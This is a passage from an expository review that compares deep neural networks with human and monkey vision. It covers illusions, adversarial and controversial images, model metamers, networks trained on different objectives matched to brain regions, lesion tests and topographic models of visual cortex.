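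People also vary widely in how strongly they experience illusions, and some illusions don't deceive some people at all. A person's susceptibility to one illusion is a poor predictor of their susceptibility to another, even a similar one. A network that reproduced the average strength of every illusion might therefore not resemble any actual person.

This variation is a weaker objection than the uncertainty about what illusions are for. Researchers could compare a group of networks with a group of people, or fit one network to each person, as Wei and colleagues did with digits. Either method would test whether a model reproduces human variation, but not whether that variation matters for recognising objects.

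Lonnqvist and colleagues contrast illusions with *crowding*, the difficulty of recognising an object when others are nearby, especially away from the centre of view. Since objects rarely appear alone, any model of human recognition should account for crowding. Under some conditions, adding more neighbouring objects makes the target easier to recognise again. Many networks fail to reproduce this improvement because they combine information from neighbouring positions, so each added object further dilutes the target's signal. Adding a stage that separates the image into groups can correct the failure, which suggests that people use some such grouping, whereas a mismatch on an illusion rarely points so directly to a missing process.

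One proposal is to study networks as a biologist studies another species. A network that recognises objects without first separating them from the background shows that recognition doesn't require this step, and raises the question of why people do it. On this view, a network that isn't subject to the Müller-Lyer illusion is also useful evidence, because it may show how a system can judge length without making the human error.

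The argument is strongest for researchers who want to understand vision in general. Someone who wants to predict how a particular picture will look to people, such as a designer checking a chart for misleading lengths, needs a model that gives the same answer people would. It doesn't matter whether the model makes the same error itself or has learned a reliable rule about when people make it. A program that measures lengths in medical scans should not make the error at all.

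## Images computed to separate networks from people

Researchers can compute pictures that mislead a neural network, because its weights determine exactly how each pixel affects its answer. Changing a photograph in a way that people barely notice can turn a network's answer from "bear" to "truck". For several years, hardly anyone tested how people respond to such pictures, although they seemed to be clear evidence that networks and people see differently.

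### How a small change flips an answer

Researchers call such a change an *adversarial perturbation*. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to make one. A program calculates whether lightening or darkening each pixel in a photograph would raise the probability of the wrong answer. It shifts every pixel slightly in that direction, then repeats the calculation. A limit on the size of the change keeps the picture close to the original. Training, by contrast, adjusts the network's weights and leaves the pictures unchanged.

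Tiny shifts can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a network's score for "truck" minus its score for "bear" were a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each number by 0.01 in the right direction would raise the sum by 150,528 × 0.0001, or about 15. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by only about 0.04. Real networks are more complicated, but they behave roughly like weighted sums over short distances. This is why random noise can leave a network's answer unchanged when a computed change of the same size makes it wrong.

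Two measures of a perturbation's size are common. One is the largest change to any single number, usually given in levels on the scale from 0 to 255 that computers use for brightness. The other is the perturbation's *length*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with the numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a length of 1.73, and doing the same to a whole picture of this size gives 388. The typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130.

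A perturbation computed for one network often misleads others, even those with a different architecture or different training pictures. This suggests that networks share features that people don't use. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, give a possible example. Owners photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so a network could learn to tell pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the picture. Such a network would be accurate on ordinary photographs, but a change to those traces would alter its answer without affecting a person's.

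### Perturbed pictures at a glance

Nobody can calculate how each pixel affects a person's answer. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) instead relied on the tendency of perturbations that mislead one observer to mislead others. The researchers computed perturbations that misled ten convolutional networks at once, each with an added first layer that blurs the outer parts of a picture, as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 levels, enough to notice on a screen.

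Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of noise, and chose between two names such as "cat" and "dog". Some pictures had no perturbation, some had one that favoured the wrong name, and some had the same perturbation upside down. A perturbation turned upside down keeps its strength and overall look but no longer lines up with the picture. The upside-down perturbations changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures, while the upright ones misled them on 57% to 89%.

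People took up to three versions of the test, one for each pair of categories, giving 91 sets of results. Accuracy was lower with the perturbation than without it in 69 of these sets, and lower with the perturbation than with its upside-down version in 61. Veerabadran and colleagues, whose first experiment appears to use the same data, found that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbation than with the upside-down one.

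A higher error rate might only mean that the perturbation hid something important, such as the edge of an ear. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included pictures for which neither name was right, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the only choices were "cat" and "dog". People chose the favoured name more than half the time for all three pairs of categories, so the perturbation influenced which wrong answer they gave. The effect was statistically significant among the faster answers but not among the slowest.

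With more time, people can usually see what a perturbed picture shows. In a version of the cat and dog test without a time limit, 50 people got 13.5% of the perturbed pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the effect on hurried people may come from the perturbation hiding detail, since the upside-down perturbation in the control covers different parts of the picture.

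### Guessing the machine's answer

Other adversarial images, called *fooling images*, are abstract patterns rather than altered photographs. A network confidently labels them as objects, such as a golden blob that it labels a bagel. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that a network has to assign a label from a fixed list, while a person can say that the pattern shows nothing. They gave people a list too, and in most experiments asked them to guess which label the network had assigned.

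Zhou and Firestone reported how many people matched the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers used the same data to calculate how often people matched it on average. The table shows both results as percentages.

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the machine's label or a random one | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
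| Choose the machine's first or second choice | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Guess the machine's label from a list of 48 | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Name the picture from a list of 48 | 90 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Match a label to one of eight noise-like pictures | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Guess how the machine misread a handwritten digit | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |

The first column makes weak agreement look strong. With 48 labels and 48 pictures, a person guessing at random would match the machine on one picture on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of the people who had exactly one. By that rule, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the pictures.

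A few pictures produced much of the agreement, such as one that the network called a chain-link fence and that does look like one. On 21 of the 48 pictures, people agreed with the network no more often than chance would predict, and on average its label ranked only ninth or tenth among people's choices.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour or simple shape. For example, the network labelled one picture, which contains a bright orange curve, "volcano". Among random labels, that may be the only one that suggests something orange and glowing, so the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives. Across ten pictures with such competing labels, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network had chosen its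 label from 1,000 options with more than 99% confidence.

Neither 28.5% nor 74% is a neutral estimate of agreement. The researchers picked the competing labels for the 28.5% result by hand to make the task hard, and the random labels used for the 74% result make it unusually easy. Dujmović and colleagues also found that for some other established methods of making fooling images, people's overall agreement with the network was no better than chance. People can therefore sometimes work out why a network gave an answer, but they wouldn't necessarily give the same answer themselves.

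### Biased but not fooled

A perturbation *biases* an observer if it shifts their choices at all in the predicted direction. It *fools* them only if they give the wrong name when the right one is available. An experiment with enough people can detect a bias that affects very few of their answers.

Veerabadran and colleagues looked for such a bias using smaller perturbations and no time limit. In their clearest experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for example a photograph of an omelette. One version was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose the picture that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Someone who preferred the cleaner picture would choose the same one both times, so that preference can't explain a bias that changes with the question.

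People chose the version that the networks favoured on 55 to 57% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was detectable even when no pixel changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. At that size, people's choices matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to compute it.

An observer who followed the perturbation on 4 trials in 100 and guessed on the rest would reach the 52% measured in people. To match the network's percentage, the observer would have to follow it on about 71 trials in 100. The pictures that biased the network most were only slightly more likely to bias people (a correlation of 0.18).

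People made relatively few errors when they saw one picture at a time and had to name it, even with changes of up to 16 levels. The results suggest that people are sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, but that these patterns have far less influence on what people think a picture shows.

In another experiment, people saw one picture perturbed using a convolutional network and one perturbed using a vision transformer, both aimed at the same category. They chose the transformer's picture as the better example of that category 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that the transformer represents images more like people do, since it had a somewhat higher shape bias (46.9% compared with 41.7%). Its perturbations also followed the edges in the photograph more closely, which may have made them easier to see. When the researchers tested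 each network separately, the perturbations biased people's choices by similar amounts (52.5% and 51.5%), and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Perturbations that change what people see

Adversarial training makes a network harder to mislead and changes which perturbations still mislead it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether these perturbations affect people more than those that mislead an ordinary network, in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*.

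The researchers used four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training of different strengths. They used each version to compute perturbations for photographs of animals, and varied the maximum length of the perturbations. Then 119 people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each, with no noise afterwards, and chose among nine categories such as dog, bird and crab.

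The ordinary network's perturbations had almost no effect on people. But perturbations of length 30 from a network with medium-strength adversarial training led people to choose something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Mixing in part of a photograph of the target animal, with the change limited to the same length, had no measurable effect.

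The method also worked on photographs from the internet (55%) and on pure noise (70%). The results were much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so these perturbations, unlike Elsayed and colleagues', didn't depend on a brief glimpse. People still needed perturbations about twice as large to change their answers as often as a second network of the same kind did.

Gaziv and colleagues compare the altered pictures to "wormholes", because each is close to the original photograph yet people put it in a different category. How surprising this is depends on what counts as close. A change of length 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, and random noise of that length doesn't stop people from recognising objects. But a change of that length, spread evenly over the picture, shifts every pixel value by about 20 levels, ten times the smallest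 limit in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment.

A perturbation of that length can also contain a lot of recognisable detail. Since the length depends on squared changes, (30/130)², or about 5%, of a typical photograph could be replaced entirely by part of another one. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, cite earlier work showing that a length above 20 is enough to fool people by pasting in another object, without using a network. The comparison with mixed photographs shows that perturbations computed with the network are far more effective than simple blending at the same length, but not that they are more effective than pasting in a small animal.

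It is therefore debatable whether these people were fooled. If changes computed using the network add enough of a bird to a photograph of a dog that most people see a bird, "bird" may be a reasonable answer. The experiment provides better evidence about the network than about people. After adversarial training, changing the network's answer often requires adding features that people also recognise, whereas patterns that mean nothing to people can change an ordinary network's answer.

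### Sensitive neurons and stable behaviour

Guo and colleagues tested whether the neurons behind object recognition are as stable as people's answers seem to be. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the ventral stream. They fitted a network to each site's responses and used it to compute the picture changes that should alter the site's activity most. They then showed the monkey the altered pictures and used the new recordings to improve the network, repeating this over six days.

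For each site, and for individual units near the end of several artificial networks, they calculated

sensitivity = average of the largest response changes found / normal spread of responses to photographs.

Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The true difference between the neurons and these two networks is probably larger, because the researchers could compute the most effective perturbations for a network directly but had to estimate them for the brain. Their estimates were still improving, since the effect of the smallest perturbations on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

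Small perturbations could reverse a neuron's apparent preference. Scientists often describe neurons in this area by the kinds of object they respond to most. With a perturbation of average length 4, a picture from a site's least preferred category produced as strong a response as one from its most preferred category. At length 10, it produced 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category. The altered pictures usually didn't look like the most preferred category to people. In a separate test, 50 people tried to detect perturbations of length 1, which already affected the neurons, and were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

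Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox, because animals seem to recognise objects reliably using neurons that are easy to disturb. One answer they propose is that recognition is less reliable than it seems, and that nobody had shown people the perturbations that would disrupt it. Gaziv and colleagues' results support this answer for large perturbations, but don't explain why people fail to notice the much smaller ones that affect neurons.

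The other proposal is that the brain corrects such disturbances, either across many neurons in the same area or at a later stage. This may not require a special mechanism, because Guo and colleagues computed each perturbation to disturb one site, and an animal's decision presumably depends on many. If a decision depended on the average of 100 neurons, and a perturbation shifted one of them by its full normal spread without affecting the others, the average would move by only a hundredth of that amount. To change the decision, the perturbation would have to push many neurons in the same direction at once. Networks with adversarial training combine sensitive units with fairly stable answers. Their units are nearly as sensitive as the neurons, but their answers resist small perturbations much better than an ordinary network's do.

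The correction could also take time. Guo and colleagues counted spikes only between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared, which leaves out most later feedback. However, Gaziv and colleagues found that longer viewing didn't protect people, although the study used larger perturbations, which may have left less of the original picture to recover.

An experiment could separate these explanations by aiming perturbations at the combined activity of many neurons while a monkey identifies the pictures. If the monkey's answers changed along with that activity, recognition would be less stable than it seems. If only the activity changed, a later stage must be correcting the disturbance.

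### Pictures on which networks disagree

To compare networks with people using adversarial perturbations, a researcher has to assume that the perturbation doesn't change the correct answer. Golan and colleagues avoid this assumption with *controversial stimuli*, pictures to which two networks give different answers. Wei and colleagues, for example, used digits that one network read as a 3 and another as a 7. People then say what each picture shows. Their answers can't agree with both networks, so they must count against at least one.

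The procedure starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to increase a score. If network A should answer 7 and network B should answer 3, the score is the smallest of four numbers:

- A's probability for 7
- 1 − A's probability for 3
- B's probability for 3
- 1 − B's probability for 7

Suppose A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.02 to 3, while B gives 0.90 to 3 and 0.05 to 7. The score is the smallest of the four numbers 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.95, which is 0.90. Golan and colleagues required at least 0.75. The score is high only if both networks are confident and each rejects the other's answer.

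In the first experiment, 30 people saw 720 controversial pictures for nine models of digit recognition and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. They rated how likely each picture was to contain each of the ten digits, and could give every digit a low rating. The researchers then correlated each person's ratings with each model's probabilities.

When both models were ordinary classifiers, the controversial pictures usually looked meaningless to people, even though one model classified a picture with high confidence as, for example, a 7 and the other as a 3. Including pictures without digits in a classifier's training didn't prevent this. The model that best predicted people's ratings was *generative*, meaning it had learned what each digit tends to look like, rather than only how to tell the digits apart. It contained a separate network for each digit and chose the digit whose network best accounted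 for the picture.

A second experiment, with 60 people and seven models, used the ten categories of CIFAR-10. The best model combined both kinds of learning. It had the same architecture as one of the ordinary classifiers, but it was also trained to recognise which pictures were typical of the training set. Networks with adversarial training came next.

Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may also involve a model of how objects look, but their evidence only partly supports this. The generative digit model predicted people's ratings of normal digits less well than the ordinary classifiers did, and its design reportedly doesn't work on CIFAR-10. On the controversial CIFAR-10 pictures alone, the combined model wasn't significantly better than the networks with adversarial training. In both experiments, the average ratings of other people predicted each person's ratings better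 than any model did.

The meaningless pictures show, as tests on photographs can't, that an ordinary classifier's category "7" can include large numbers of patterns that no person would accept as a digit. The classifier learns to distinguish 3s from 7s, but it isn't trained to distinguish 7s from images that aren't digits.

### Pictures that a network treats as the same

A system is *invariant* to a difference if the difference doesn't affect its response. Recognition depends on invariance, since a cat has to be recognized in different kinds of light. Adversarial perturbations show that networks aren't invariant to some changes that people ignore. Networks may also be invariant to differences that are obvious to people.

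The term *metamers* comes from research on colour, where two different mixtures of light can look identical because they affect the eye's three types of colour sensor equally. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for artificial networks. They recorded the activity that a photograph produced in one layer of a network, then started from random noise and adjusted the noise until it produced almost the same activity in that layer. In a feed-forward network, two pictures that produce the same activity in one layer also do so in every later layer, so the network gives both the same label.

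People then chose one of 16 categories for each picture. This is a lenient test, because the metamer only has to be recognisable as the same kind of object as the photograph. People could recognise metamers from the early layers, but their accuracy fell for later layers and was close to chance for the last ones. Many metamers from the last layers looked like noise. The result was the same for ten networks, including five trained on larger collections of pictures, and for networks trained without labels. It was similar for networks that recognise speech, whose metamers were sounds that people couldn't identify as words.

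The late layers of these networks have therefore discarded information that people need to recognise an object. This needn't reduce a network's accuracy on photographs, because the network only needs enough information to tell photographed objects apart. Its training never penalises it for treating a photograph of a cat and a particular pattern of noise as the same.

Some of these invariances are specific to a single network. When other networks couldn't recognise a network's metamers, people usually couldn't either. If discarding this information were simply part of recognising objects, the other networks should have discarded it too and recognised the metamers. Changes to training or architecture made metamers easier for people to recognise, but for every network, people still found late-layer metamers much harder to recognise than photographs. Networks that predicted brain activity better,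 or resisted adversarial perturbations better, didn't necessarily have more recognisable metamers.

Metamers for a network show which changes to an image leave the network's responses the same, but not which changes people fail to see. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how large a change must be for people to see it. The study used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which had matched human metamers best in earlier work, to alter a photograph in several ways. Each alteration changed which units in a layer tend to respond together, the same description of texture that style transfer uses. People saw the original and the altered picture for 200 milliseconds each, then one of them again, and said which one was repeated. A program adjusted the size of the alteration based on their answers to find the point at which they could just see a difference.

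People were less sensitive to alterations based on an early layer than to those based on a late one. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well at early stages, where it responds to differences that people don't see. Feather and colleagues found the greatest mismatch in late layers, but the two findings are compatible because the experiments measure different things. An early layer can preserve everything people need to recognise an object and also respond to details they can't see.

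The comparison between layers depends on how the researchers scaled the alterations. They measured each alteration relative to how much the same feature varied across 1,000 photographs. On that scale, a one-unit step may change the visible picture less in an early layer than in a late one. They also tested only texture-like features in a single network, so the result may not apply to features that represent an object's shape.

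## Are brain regions like networks trained on separate objectives?

The comparisons of errors set a whole person against a single network. Most of those networks had one objective, such as naming the object in a photograph, while a person also uses sight to catch a ball, read a facial expression and walk through a doorway. If different parts of the visual brain learn to do different things, the proper counterpart of a network may be a brain region rather than a person. The argument has four steps:

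1. What a network represents depends heavily on its objective.
2. Different objectives shape different regions of the brain.
3. A region may therefore resemble a network trained on the matching objective.
4. A person's answer draws on many regions, so a mismatch between a person and one network doesn't show that the two learn differently.

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, proposed that the brain learns by reducing many quantities, called *cost functions*, which differ between areas and change as a child develops. One area might reduce errors of movement, and another might reduce surprise at visual input. The brain itself would have to generate the signals that drive this learning, since nobody labels an infant's surroundings. For example, an area might start with a crude built-in rule that two dots above a line are a face,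 and later use social reward signals from other areas to help it learn to distinguish facial expressions. Marblestone and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and suggested experiments that could test it.

Scholte, Losch and colleagues (2018), in *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions and multi-task deep neural networks*, applied the idea to vision. Besides the ventral stream, the brain has a *dorsal stream*, which runs from the primary visual cortex towards the top of the head and helps to guide actions such as reaching. Scholte and colleagues suggest that the two streams exist because recognising an object and acting on it have little in common. But neuroscientists don't agree on how many streams there are, so it isn't clear which parts of the visual brain should each be assigned an objective. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (2023), a review,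 lists proposals for at least three dorsal pathways, up to six ventral systems and a further stream for social perception.

### How much the objective changes a network

Two networks with the same design can organise their layers very differently after different training. Yang, Gee and Shi (2024), in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, took several vision transformers and worked out which layer best predicted the response of each small piece of the visual brain. The brain data came from three people who viewed thousands of photographs in a scanner.

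To measure whether a network's layers follow the order of the brain's areas, the researchers gave each area a position: 0 for V1, 0.33 for V2 and V3, 0.66 for a region that responds to places, and 1 for a region that responds to bodies. They numbered the network's layers from 0 (first) to 1 (last), then fitted a line relating each area's position to that of its best-matching layer. A slope near 1 means later areas match later layers, and a slope near 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

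MAE is a network trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs. Its largest version and a large version of CLIP each predicted 13.2% of the variation in brain responses, a figure that is low partly because it isn't corrected for noise in the recordings. The slope was 0.53 for CLIP but only 0.20 for MAE. Two networks can therefore have the same encoding score even though they are organised differently.

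Yang and colleagues also report that CLIP better predicts regions that respond to faces and bodies, while MAE and SAM, a network trained to outline objects, better predict early visual areas. Their figures support the claim about faces and bodies more clearly. For each piece of brain, they measured how far each network fell short of the best one, so lower is better. In the face region, the shortfall was 0.005 for CLIP, 0.017 for MAE and 0.056 for SAM. In V1 the three were close, at 0.032 for CLIP, 0.031 for MAE and 0.037 for SAM.

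CLIP was also trained on about a billion pictures and MAE on about a million, so the objective may not explain all of the difference. Some changes of objective make little difference to how well a network matches the brain. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) found that a network trained without labels predicted responses across the ventral stream about as well as networks trained to name categories.

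### Matching tasks to regions

To isolate the effect of the objective, Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks*, used 18 networks that had learned from the same images and shared the same design up to the final stages, but were each trained on a different task. Some tasks concerned the flat image, such as finding edges or removing noise. Others concerned three-dimensional layout, such as judging which way a surface faces. Still others concerned meaning, such as deciding whether a room is a kitchen.

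Sixteen people viewed indoor scenes in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Dwivedi and colleagues compared the scans with the networks using representational similarity analysis, which describes each brain region or network layer by a table of distances between its responses to different images. For each region, they calculated how much of the variation in its table they could predict from a network's tables, which came from the last two layers of the architecture common to all the networks.

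The best-matching task varied across the brain in an orderly way. The network trained on edge detection best matched V1, V2, V4 and the lower part of V3. Two later ventral regions best matched a network that divides a scene into labelled objects, and two dorsal regions best matched networks trained on three-dimensional tasks. For several other regions, the best matches included both three-dimensional and semantic tasks. In nine regions, the three best networks together explained more than 60% of the variation not due to noise in the recordings.

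Several networks often predicted the same region, and much of what they predicted overlapped. To separate their contributions, Dwivedi and colleagues calculated how much each network adds to the others. In an invented example, an edge network alone predicts 30% of the variation in a region, a noise-removal network alone predicts 28%, and both together predict 32%. The edge network adds 4 points (32 − 28), the noise-removal network adds 2 (32 − 30), and they share the remaining 26. Networks with similar tasks add little to each other, even if both are good models of the region, so the researchers decline to rank the tasks in some of the mixed regions.

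The best match among 18 tasks may not be a region's objective. All 18 came from a collection of computer vision tasks for indoor scenes, so a region that learned to recognise faces could only be matched to the closest scene task. The answer can also change with the method. Dwivedi and colleagues matched human V4 with edge detection, but Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, linked monkey V4 to tasks about what things are. Human and monkey V4 may differ, or the matching procedure may not fully account for the type of recording and the choice of pictures.

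Networks trained on moving images suggest another objective for the dorsal stream, one that networks trained on still images of rooms could not have revealed. According to *STSBench* (2026), Mineault and colleagues compared a network trained to recognise actions in videos with one trained to estimate the viewer's own movement, and concluded that the dorsal stream is optimised for estimating the viewer's movement.

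Researchers can also start with brain activity and test which tasks it supports. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity and functional specialization* describes networks trained to reproduce the activity of single brain regions. The network fitted to the *fusiform face area*, a region that responds strongly to faces, provided better features for telling individual faces apart than networks fitted to other regions or a network trained on a visual task. This links the region to identifying faces without assuming an objective, though activity useful for that task could have arisen from training for something else.

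### Faces and objects in one network

Nancy Kanwisher, who identified the fusiform face area in the 1990s, wanted to know why the brain processes faces separately from other objects. According to *A tale of two lexica*, she and her colleagues reasoned that the separation could be an accident of evolution or could have a computational advantage. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues, 2022), they trained one network to identify faces and another with the same design to categorise objects. Each did worse than the other at the task it wasn't trained for, so features that suit one task don't automatically suit the other.

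The researchers then trained a single network to recognise both faces and objects. Michalowski (2022) reports in *An optimized solution for face recognition* that the training pictures showed the faces of more than 1,700 people and hundreds of kinds of object. The network processed faces and objects together in its early stages but developed separate units for them in later ones. The brain has a similar arrangement, with shared early areas and a face region further along. Since nothing in the network's design favoured faces, a brain might not need an innate face mechanism to develop a face region.

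A talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide describes a control in which researchers combined object recognition with the recognition of food or cars, for which the brain apparently has no special region. The network separated these tasks less. Food is now a less convincing example, because *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) reports a pattern of activity in the human ventral stream that is selective for food, alongside patterns for faces, bodies, scenes and words.

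Scholte and colleagues had already tested whether unrelated tasks cause networks to split. They trained two copies of AlexNet on about half a million photographs, each overlaid with one of 15 three-letter labels. One copy had to name the object's broad category and its narrower type, and the other had to name the object and read the label. In the first copy, the two tasks shared features at every layer, while in the second they shared fewer and fewer features towards the later layers.

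Josh McDermott's group found a similar result for hearing when it searched for a network that could recognise both words and types of music, as described in Quanta Magazine's *Deep Neural Networks Help to Explain Living Brains* (2020). Networks with separate pathways did better than fully shared ones. A network with seven shared layers followed by two branches of five layers did almost as well as the fully separate ones and needed less computation. *From Tasks to Topology* (2025) found that a single network trained to classify objects and predict how to grasp them developed distinct pathways resembling the ventral and dorsal streams.

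Kanwisher concludes that the brain processes faces and objects separately because an optimised solution does so. The experiments show only that training can find such a solution. To show that it is the best one, researchers would have to compare it with a network of equal size forced to share its later layers between faces and objects. *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* (2024) finds that separate streams make networks more accurate and efficient. It also finds that a stream devoted to shape keeps some information about location because this helps with its own task. Brain regions could therefore overlap in the information they carry and still have separate objectives.

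The face and object experiment is less helpful for deciding whether the brain has several objectives. The researchers put people's names and object categories in a single list of answers, which Dobs calls "just one big task". The network split even though its only objective was correct labelling. The split required a mixture of contents that need different features.

### The lesion test

Much of the evidence for specialised brain regions comes from people with brain damage. If an injury destroys someone's ability to recognise faces but leaves object recognition intact, the damaged area appears to be important for faces in particular. One such case isn't enough, because faces may simply be harder to recognise than objects, and almost any injury would then affect face recognition first. Neurologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which an injury somewhere else impairs object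 recognition but leaves face recognition intact.

Researchers can run the same test on a network by setting the activity of chosen units to zero and measuring how much accuracy drops. The table shows an invented example, with results in percent.

| Units switched off | Accuracy on faces | Accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 |
| Group A | 55 | 77 |
| Group B | 86 | 45 |

Switching off group A lowers performance by 35 points on faces and 3 on objects, while switching off group B lowers it by 4 on faces and 35 on objects. The two groups must contribute differently, because if one task were just easier to disrupt, switching off either group would hurt that task more.

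With a network, unlike a patient, the experimenter can choose exactly which units to remove, then put them back and try another group. But *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) warns that lesions made one at a time can be misleading, even when they produce a double dissociation. For example, if either of two groups can do a job without the other, removing just one has no effect, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

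A bigger difficulty for the separate-objectives argument is that a double dissociation shows only that two groups of units do different work, not that they learned from different objectives.

### Specialised units from one objective

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) demonstrated this in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs with a *contrastive* objective. This self-supervised objective trains the network to represent altered copies of one photograph similarly and different photographs differently, without using category labels.

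They then looked for specialised units the way neuroscientists look for the fusiform face area, by showing the network pictures from several categories and finding units that responded more strongly to one category than to the rest. They found separate groups for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for one of these four categories. In a network with random weights, 14.6% were, but their preferences were much weaker and disappeared when the researchers switched to a second set of pictures.

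For the lesion test, Prince and colleagues added a simple classifier that read ImageNet's 1,000 categories from the network's second-to-last layer. The correct category was among its top five answers 61.5% of the time. They switched off all the face units and recorded how much accuracy fell for each category, which gave a list of 1,000 losses. They did the same for the body, scene and word units. If every lesion had harmed the same categories, the lists would have correlated strongly. The average correlation between pairs of lists was 0.02, and the correlation between the face and scene lists was −0.21.

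So a neurologist who examined this network might well conclude that its parts had learned separate tasks. The units also helped predict activity in the matching regions of the human brain, even when each prediction could use only a few units and couldn't subtract any of them. On this account, specialisation comes from the pictures, because a network that has to distinguish 1.2 million varied photographs needs some features that tell faces apart and others that tell rooms apart. It would develop different features if it were trained only on faces.

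This explanation depends on the training images, which weren't neutral in Prince and colleagues' experiment. People assembled ImageNet to represent 1,000 named categories, and photographers usually center the object of interest. A network trained without labels can still benefit from those choices. Training on continuous video from a camera on a child's head would be a harder test of whether a contrastive objective is enough.

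### Where the specialised units lie

Face-selective neurons in the brain also sit close together, whereas the units in an ordinary network layer have no positions except those that correspond to places in the image. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) arranged a network's representation of objects on a flat map so that similar responses were near each other. Regions for faces and scenes appeared on the map, although the representation was shared, without separate modules.

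Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024) made position part of the training in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*. They placed the units of each convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 on an imaginary sheet of cortex and minimised

total loss = task loss + 0.25 × (spatial loss in layer 1 + spatial loss in layer 2 + ...).

The task loss came from the self-supervised method SimCLR. The spatial loss is low when nearby units respond more alike than distant ones. This arrangement might benefit a brain because it shortens the connections between neurons that work together.

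V1 contains a map of the edge orientations its neurons prefer, with preferences changing gradually from place to place. At points called *pinwheels*, all the orientations meet, like the spokes of a wheel. The table compares an early layer of the network with V1 in macaque monkeys. The ranges cover repeated training runs that started from different random weights.

| Measure | Random weights | Task loss only | Task and spatial loss | Macaque V1 |
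|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with sharp orientation preference | 1–3% | 35–50% | 20–31% | 45% |
| Smoothness of the orientation map | 0.03–0.04 | 0.28–0.39 | 0.64–0.83 | 0.68 |
| Pinwheel density | 0 | 0.2–0.8 | 2.0–2.3 | about 3.1 |

The spatial loss made the map much more like V1's but reduced the share of sharply tuned units below the monkey's. In a later layer, it also produced patches selective for categories such as faces and places, whose number and size matched those in people. The network recognised objects slightly less accurately, at 43.9% compared with 48.5% when trained on the task alone.

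Some of the resemblance to the brain was built in. Margalit and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 because it best reproduced the organisation of real brains, and based the size of each sheet on measurements of human cortex. But they didn't train the network to produce pinwheels or face patches, and a single weight worked for both early and late areas.

In *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex* (2023), Finzi, Margalit and colleagues extended this model to the dorsal stream and to a *lateral* stream on the side of the brain. They also trained networks on the behaviours that neuroscientists usually assign to each stream. These networks predicted the brain's responses and layout poorly, while the self-supervised network with the spatial constraint predicted the responses of all three streams and their separation on the cortex.

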